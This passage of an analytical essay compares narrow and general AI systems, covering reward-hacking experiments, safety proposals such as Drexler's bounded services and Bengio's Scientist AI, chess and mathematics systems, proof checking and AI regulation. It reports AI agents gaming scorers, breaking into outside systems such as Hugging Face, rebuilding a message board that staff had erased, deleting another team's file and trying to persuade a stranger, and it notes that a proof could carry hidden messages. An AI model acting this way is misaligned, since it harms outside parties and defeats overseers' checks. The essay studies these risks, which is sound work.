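Experiments suggest that this kind of influence is common. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% of agents cheated. After seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A boat-racing agent that discovers the lagoon, by contrast, has no way to tell another agent about it.

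### The two groups compared

| Case | What it could represent | What it could touch | People affected | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat-racing agent | One video game | Boat controls | None | The end of the run |
| CoinRun agent | One platform game | Running and jumping | None | The end of the level |
| KataGo | Go positions | Moves on a board | None beyond its opponents | The end of the game |
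| Mythos 5 in the AISI test | Software, companies, people and their habits | The open internet | A maintainer and other GitHub users | A human reviewer, then AISI's security team |
| OpenAI's agents | Their own scorer, networks, each other | Internal systems, then the internet | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Security staff at both companies |

Each general agent could represent something outside its task that mattered to its score. Mythos 5 could model a stranger well enough to invent people who might persuade him. OpenAI's agents could model the scorer as software with an author, a published description and a company that might hold more information. KataGo's objective is also a kind of scorer, but its model can't represent where that scorer runs.

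They also differ in how they respond to obstacles. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the system that hosted the message board, incidentally erasing the board. By 8 July the agents had made a new one. An engine that killed other programs by accident would not have responded this way to a new memory limit. Soares expects this persistence from systems that can complete long tasks, and here the agents directed it at obstacles that people had put there deliberately.

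People could stop the game agents without outwitting them. Stopping the general agents depended on people noticing in time, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases they only narrowly did. Even so, a careful maintainer and ordinary security work were enough, and neither incident came close to catastrophe.

These cases fit the claim that reach turns a small fault into a larger harm, but they are weak evidence for how much of the difference in harm reach explains, because the tasks were very different. AISI and OpenAI had asked their agents to break into things, whereas OpenAI had asked the boat-racing agent to play a game. An agent that is already hacking one computer is closer to hacking the wrong one than an agent playing a game is.

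The general agents also looked worse than they would in ordinary use because safeguards were missing. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. For example, a model that did so in one run out of ten without them would do so in fewer than one in a thousand with them. A company that runs millions of agents would still see many cases.

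Incidents also get attention because they are unusual. After finding that Claude models had broken into outside systems in earlier tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents and no others of similar severity. In all four, the test's developers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. Dividing four by 481 million would understate the risk in hacking tests, because the search included huge numbers of transcripts from tasks that gave a model little reason or opportunity to attack anyone.

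### Differences between general agents

General agents cheat at different rates, so generality alone does not cause this behaviour. The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), its test for reward hacking runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

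In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. All four are general systems and faced the same scenarios, so the distinction between narrow and general systems cannot explain the gap. Differences in training probably explain much of it. Ability may also explain some, since a model that can do the task properly has less need to cheat.

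AISI's figures support the same conclusion. Mythos 5 attempted an attack about 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1, although both models had the same reach in the test. Some of the improvement may come from Mythos 5.1 being more aware that it was being tested.

A model's cheating rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode. Models seem to cheat more on very hard tasks. At OpenAI, the 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

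It is likely that training affects how often an agent tries something it shouldn't, while the agent's reach limits how bad the result can be. A game agent that cheats in every run harms nobody, but a general agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs could do serious damage if it controlled something important.

### An experiment that would isolate reach

To measure the effect of reach, researchers would have to give the same faulty goal to systems that differ only in reach. They could adapt Palisade's experiment by making the goal to have a file on the computer record a win against Stockfish, which is a slightly wrong version of winning at chess. The same language model, with the same instructions and safeguards, would play under four conditions.

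| Condition | Actions available | Worst likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal moves | A lost game |
| 2 | Moves, and files on the game computer | A false result |
| 3 | The same, and a simulated network | Damage to other simulated computers |
| 4 | The same, and messages to simulated people | Deception or threats |

The researchers would record how often the model tried to cheat and how much damage each attempt would have done. If the rate stayed the same from the second condition to the fourth while the damage grew, greater reach would be making an existing fault more harmful. If the rate also grew, the extra opportunities would be causing more cheating as well. If neither grew, that model's training would be preventing the increase, and access to a network would matter less than the central position suggests. With 200 runs per condition, a rate of 10% would have a margin of error of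 about four percentage points.

This varies only the action space. To vary the world model, researchers would need a chess network with the same extra outputs and comparable practice in using them. Such a network might find a way to change the file by chance, as the tic-tac-toe network found that it could crash its opponents, but it could not work out in advance that the file was worth changing. Repeating the experiment with models from several developers, with safeguards on and off, would show how much the action space matters compared with training.

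The main difficulty is that a model may recognise the simulation and behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replayed incident for this reason. The problem would probably be greatest in the fourth condition, because simulated people are harder to make convincing than simulated files, and researchers can't ethically use real people who don't know about the test.

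## Whether useful power can be had without general capability

The game agents with faulty goals were neither harmful nor useful outside their games. A company that wants to develop a new drug cannot use an agent that only steers a boat in a video game. If narrow systems are safer, the practical question is whether they could do enough of the work that people now want general agents to do.

Whether useful power requires general capability depends on what the power is for. Some writers hope that AI will cure diseases and raise living standards. Others also want it to protect the world from dangerous AI built by someone else, which may be much harder.

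### Many bounded services

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building advanced AI as a tool that answers requests but takes no action of its own. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car.

A route planner meets only one need, but *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer Eric Drexler, proposes meeting nearly all needs with a large collection of such systems. It describes AI as a set of services, such as translating a document or designing a bridge. Each service has a limited task and limited time and computing power to do it. Developing AI would itself be a group of services, so the collection could keep growing until it covered everything a general agent can do, without any single service needing goals that spanned all those tasks.

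An earlier paper explains how developers might get narrow specialists out of a powerful AI that nobody understands. As Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, sets it out, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Developers ask the powerful AI to write the smallest possible system that can still learn well. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the number of bits it takes to write the system down.
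2. The small system arrives almost empty. Facts take up space, and a learner doesn't need to contain a vocabulary or a plan for the outside world in order to learn.
3. Developers teach copies of it only what a speciality requires, and keep a record of everything they put in.
4. After each task they can restart from a saved copy, so that the specialist doesn't build up a picture of the world from the jobs it receives.

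The specialists could still be extremely powerful. Drexler's examples include superintelligent theorem provers and systems that design hypersonic aircraft. He also recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers. Omohundro described a similar chess robot, on a smaller scale, well over a decade later. A specialist that had learned the rules of chess and nothing about physics could not form the subgoal Minsky described.

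Drexler himself sees two difficulties. A clever system may infer a great deal from a small sample of everyday knowledge, and it can be very hard to judge how much. Safe parts can also combine into a risky whole, as in Carlsmith's example of a chief executive assembled from modules. A third difficulty, which has become clearer since Drexler wrote, is that withholding broad knowledge from a specialised system may make it worse at its task. Developers now mostly train a model on a huge range of text first and specialise it afterwards, because the broad training helps with the special task.

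### Knowledge without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have broad knowledge but no goals. Its world model would produce theories that might explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a researcher asked whether a molecule would shrink a tumour, the system might answer 30%, but it would have no preference about the outcome.

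Even a forecast can change events. An election prediction, for example, may affect who votes. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system answer as if it did not exist, or as if its answers had no effect. They also want a training objective with a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so that more computing power would bring the system closer to those probabilities. They contrast this with current models, which in some experiments have become more deceptive with more training.

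Scientists could use the Scientist AI to decide which experiments to run, and operators could use it to check the actions of ordinary agents. Suppose an agent proposes to send some code to a stranger, and the Scientist AI estimates a 2% chance of serious harm. If the operators accept at most 0.01%, the code is not sent. The AISI replays give some reason to separate the judge from the actor, since Mythos 5 often said that its attack would be harmful and then carried it out. A guardrail would have used that answer to block the attack. But this works only if the judge is honest, and most of the difficulty is in building an honest judge.

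Turning a Scientist AI into an agent would be fairly easy. A user could list a thousand possible actions, ask how likely each one is to make him rich, take the best one and repeat the process. This loop is a planner in which the Scientist AI is the world model and the user supplies the search, the actions and the objective. So the proposal reduces the danger of a system developing its own goals, but does much less to stop people from giving it goals.

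Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, would permit AI systems with any two of three properties: high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) says that the danger lies in combining all three, and that "AGI" is best read as autonomous general intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous and good at its job but narrow, while a chatbot that waits for questions may be broad and clever but has little autonomy. Aguirre proposes rules that become stricter as a system gains more of the three properties, and a limit on computing power of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it.

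Aguirre's list resembles the three pillars of Bengio and colleagues, but it includes generality instead of the range of actions open to a system. The difference matters for a program that controls missiles. Such a program could be autonomous and highly capable, but only within one narrow domain, so Aguirre's list would place it outside the most dangerous group.

### Why developers build agents

Under these proposals, developers would leave out something customers want. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools.

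A tool has an economic disadvantage because it has to wait for a person. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps that a program can do in two seconds each. Working alone, the program finishes in about 33 minutes. If somebody spends a minute approving each step, the job takes about 17 hours. A company could have people review only the 20 riskiest steps, which would add just 20 minutes, but the program would then be acting as an agent for the other 980.

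The other reason is that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent as well as more useful. A program learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, and computes more efficiently if it can choose what to compute next. AlphaGo does this on a small scale when it chooses which branch of its search tree to simulate next.

The economic prediction has held up well, as AI companies now sell agents that write software and use the internet for hours at a time. Branwen's argument about intelligence is also sound, but it gives less reason for alarm, because a system can make its own decisions about computation without being able to act on anything else. AlphaZero is an example. A developer could therefore let a system make these internal choices without giving it access to outside resources such as a bank account.

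Developers also have a financial reason to pursue generality. Russell expects general-purpose AI to be worth much more than a set of narrow systems. He imagines using it to give everyone on Earth the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile of income, which would raise the world's annual output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13,500 trillion today (674 ÷ 0.05).

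This figure is the value of a much richer world, not of the part of that wealth that narrow systems could provide. Russell thinks they would fall well short because of the coordination required. Building a factory currently takes specialists in many disciplines, organised into layers of contractors and subcontractors, and a general system could do without most of that organisation. Drexler would reply that coordination can be a service too, but a service that coordinates all the others would need to understand a good deal about their work, so it would be the least narrow part of his scheme.

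### Plans that nobody can check

In a series of written discussions in late 2021, Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah considered whether narrow systems could protect the world from dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expected that once one developer could build an AI able to destroy the world, many others would be able to within three months to two years. He thought somebody would therefore have to use an early system for a "pivotal act" that stopped the rest. His usual example was releasing tiny self-copying machines that melt the world's graphics processors, though he said he had in mind a different act that would be easier to make safe.

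In a draft summary, Shah wrote that narrow systems might be able to save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out the systems' helpful plans but not their destructive ones. He attributed the idea to Ngo, who disowned it. Ngo thought plenty of people would be willing to use narrow systems destructively. He had meant a broader category than narrow AI, covering any system less general or less agent-like than one that could take over. A very knowledgeable system that only answered questions might qualify, and it might help people work out how to make stronger systems safe.

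Yudkowsky answered that the danger comes from the work itself. He compared asking for a system that is weak enough to be safe but can still do world-saving work to asking for water that isn't wet. He said building his tiny machines would take megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and no human could check what all the instructions were for. Anything lethal in the plan would be just as lethal if people carried it out.

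Yudkowsky also pressed Shah to say what a safe and narrow assistant would do. Shah suggested literature reviews, and systems that translate a neural network's internal activity into human concepts. Yudkowsky replied that if literature reviews could save the world, somebody should already be paying people $50 million to write them. He added that the translations might show that a system was planning to kill everyone without showing how to make it stop. Shah thought developers could use what they found to retrain the system.

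Shah's better reply was that a system that only states plans has to be more intelligent to be deadly than one that also acts on them. If people have to carry out a plan, it can kill everyone only if it is too complicated for them to see that it would. People might therefore have time to use such systems to solve the rest of the problem before the systems become intelligent enough to be deadly.

Yudkowsky's argument is strong when safety depends on one huge "pivotal act" with instructions that nobody can understand. It is much weaker for plans that people can carry out in stages, such as a vaccine that goes through clinical trials. Its strength therefore depends a good deal on whether a pivotal act is needed, or whether agreements between governments and many smaller improvements would be enough. Ngo was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about such agreements.

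Shah asked what kind of system would cause the catastrophe, and Yudkowsky suggested something like a scaled-up MuZero. When Shah asked about its training, Yudkowsky listed all the video games, all available text and images, computer puzzles, and physical tasks with robots and webcams. His example of a dangerous MuZero therefore involves a far broader domain as well as more computing power.

### Specialists and generalists at chess

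Chess strongly favors narrow systems, and they excel at it. General models were surprisingly bad at it until recently. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 language models playing as Black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Models without special training in reasoning won an average of 0.7% of their games and lost nearly three-quarters of them by failing to follow instructions. Reasoning models won 45%. OpenAI's o3, on a low reasoning setting, reached a rating of about 758 against a chess engine, only slightly above the average player on Chess.com.

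Part of the difficulty was knowing which moves were legal. On Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform where models play each other, a model gets three more tries after an illegal or badly formatted move and then forfeits. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weakest of the models selected in February 2026 usually needed more than five retries a game and often more than ten, while Google's Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2. Most errors came later in the game, once the models had left the openings they had probably memorised. A typical mistake was to leave the king in check. AlphaZero can't make this mistake, because it chooses only from a list of legal moves.

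By October 2026, general models were playing chess at the level of strong amateurs. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimate ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models may be stronger. The engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero remain far ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their April 2026 ratings from a list based on games between computers.

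| Player | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| o3, low reasoning setting | 758 | Chess.com, estimated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | Lichess, estimated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | Lichess, estimated |
| QUEEN | 2697 | Lichess, estimated |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 | Lichess blitz |
| DeepMind's chess transformer, no search | 2895 | Lichess blitz |
| Leela Chess Zero | 3444 | Computer games only |
| Stockfish | 3652 | Computer games only |

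Rating differences are meaningful only within one scale. A gap of 400 points means the stronger player should score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. By that formula, DeepMind's transformer would score about 98% against Gemini 3.1 Pro without looking any moves ahead.

QUEEN is the most interesting entry because Bhaskar and colleagues built it by joining a specialist to a generalist. The specialist is a Leela network with 240 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which plays very well but can't explain anything. The generalist is a small language model with three billion parameters and almost no knowledge of chess. The researchers added connections that let the language model read the chess network's internal activity, and trained it to answer questions about positions. The model then improved through a verbal version of AlphaZero's cycle. It analysed the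 positions after its best candidate moves, combined the results into an explanation of the current position, and trained on that explanation. After seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

The resulting program is about a thousandth the size of the leading general models, would score about 95% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and can produce explanations of its moves. This is close to what Drexler had in mind, with one component providing expertise in the subject and another handling communication with people. It suggests that bounded services can beat a general model at a well-defined task.

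A customer might still prefer the general model. It can play passable chess and also answer email, and if it has access to a computer it can run Stockfish. General models have uneven abilities, though. In Game Arena's tests, Gemini 3 Pro led at chess but lost money at poker, while GPT-5.2 came fourth at chess and won the most at poker.

### From AlphaProof to the Riemann hypothesis

AI for mathematics began in much the same way, with a specialist system built on AlphaZero's method. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each position in its search is a list of what remains to be proved, each move is a line of proof, and the program succeeds when Lean accepts the whole proof. Lean is therefore an exact world model, as the rules of chess are for AlphaZero. DeepSeek failed to make tree search work on ordinary written reasoning, partly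 because it couldn't train a network to judge unfinished arguments. Judging unfinished proofs was probably easier for AlphaProof because Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved after every line.

In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

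General models overtook it within a year. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that by autumn 2026 another general model, GPT-6 Astra, had the highest score on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks.

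On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the newsletter Understanding AI reported that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's general model. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

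The specialists kept their lead in chess but lost it in mathematics. One likely reason is that a chess program needs no information from outside the game and can generate endless practice by playing itself. A mathematician has to decide which ideas might help, and many of the clues are in books and papers written for people, which a general model learns from in its broad training. Another possible reason is that companies have spent far more on general models than on theorem provers. We therefore know from the Riemann proof that a general model could do it, but not whether a narrow one could have.

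In the 2021 discussions, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his view ruled out AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said that it ruled out very little. He thought a shallow system might prove one theorem just beyond human reach by learning a vast number of patterns through self-play. But he warned Ngo against treating mathematical ability as separate from other abilities, because people prove theorems with the same minds they use to make axes and manipulate each other.

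There is some support for both Ngo's and Yudkowsky's views. AI has made dramatic progress in mathematics without causing any deaths, as Ngo hoped. But the system that made this progress can also write software and discuss its own shutdown, so it is not a shallow prover. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that these abilities would arrive together.

### What a proof checker changes

A theorem prover falls between a chess engine and a general agent. Its subject is closed and its results are checkable, as in chess, but some of those results are useful elsewhere. Russell notes that engineers already routinely use automated reasoning to verify computer chip designs before production and to check software and security protocols. A better prover could show, for example, that a web server never reads memory it shouldn't. That would rule out a class of attacks, whether by a person or an AI.

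| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof | Claude, proving a theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Rules of chess | Lean | Lean, and much of human knowledge |
| Actions | Legal moves | Lines of proof | Lines of proof, and anything else its tools allow |
| Check on the result | Rules of chess | Lean | Lean |
| Use outside the subject | Almost none | Software and chips | Very wide |

In all three columns, the check doesn't depend on trusting whoever produced the answer. A person reading 17 million lines at one line a second would need more than six months without a break, but Lean's core, a fairly small program that applies fixed rules of logic, can check them instead. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about instructions too long for anyone to check, because people can accept a proof from an AI they don't trust at all.

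Anyone relying on the proof must still check that the formal statement means what they think it means, and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. A prover that searched hard enough might also find a fault in the checker and "prove" something false, which would be specification gaming in a new setting. Using several independent checkers makes this much less likely.

A correct proof can also contain a hidden message or malicious code, since Lean files are programs as well as proofs and 17 million lines leave plenty of room for either. A cautious laboratory could check the proof on a sealed computer that reports only "accepted" or "rejected", which is far too little information for a system to persuade anyone of anything beyond the theorem. But the laboratory would then learn that the theorem is true but not why, and the ideas in a proof are often worth more to mathematicians than confirmation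 that it is correct. Yudkowsky made a similar reservation in 2021, when he was interested in what a pure theorem prover might do for the world as long as it did not have to explain its theorems to humans.

A checker tests only the answer, not how the system got it. OpenAI's agents also had automatically scored tasks, and they broke into Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer. A general model working on a theorem could do the same if it were connected to the internet. AlphaProof could not, because it can only write the next line of a proof. The narrow prover is therefore safer for the same result, and a general model needs external restrictions to be nearly as safe.

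Few of the benefits on Russell's list can be checked automatically. Nobody can define in Lean what it means for a drug to be safe or for a company to treat its customers fairly. Engineers can prove that a bridge design satisfies certain equations, but surveyors have to determine whether those equations describe the ground under the bridge. Where automatic checks exist, narrow systems can supply a lot of useful power. Elsewhere people have to rely on trials, experience and judgement, which are slower and easier to fool.

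### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have had to define generality while this argument remains unresolved. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places special duties on developers of general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Developers have further duties if their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ operations.

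"Significant generality" is hard to apply, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a rough test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude models that exceed that amount of computation but do only a narrow job. Their examples include transcribing speech, sharpening images, modelling the weather and playing chess or video games.

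The test needs both parts. Outside estimates put AlphaGo Zero's training above 10²³ operations, so a rule based on computing power alone would have classified a Go program as general-purpose AI.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The order thus treated one kind of narrow model as more worrying than a general model trained with the same amount of computation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

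| | EU definition and guidelines | US order (revoked) | Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it looks at | Range of tasks, with computing power as a guide | Computing power and type of data | Autonomy, generality and intelligence together |
| Chess engine | Outside | Outside | Outside the strictest group |
| Large biological design model | Usually outside | Above 10²³ operations | Outside the strictest group |
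| Leading general agent | Inside | Above 10²⁶ operations | In the strictest group |

The European test is a sensible way to find systems that could act across many domains, but it misses dangerous narrow models, such as one that designs viruses but writes no English. Other parts of the Act regulate narrow systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, though the Act exempts military AI. The definition also applies to models individually, so someone could combine twenty excluded models into a system as broad as a general agent, and it would still cover none of them. It also excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, yet an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

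The American order would have covered large biological models, but biology was the only dangerous subject for which it set a lower threshold. It set none for programs that plan chemical syntheses or find flaws in software. It also did not count the computing power a system uses after training, which is when a tree search runs.

Fixed reporting thresholds also go out of date. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024, performance that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ by December 2026. A developer could then build an equally capable model without having to report it.

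Aguirre's proposal comes closest to the central position about takeover because it explicitly includes autonomy. Autonomy is also the easiest of his three properties to change after an inspection. A company can submit a chatbot that only answers questions, and a customer can connect it the same day to a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out its replies. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, but both can change once someone else has the model.
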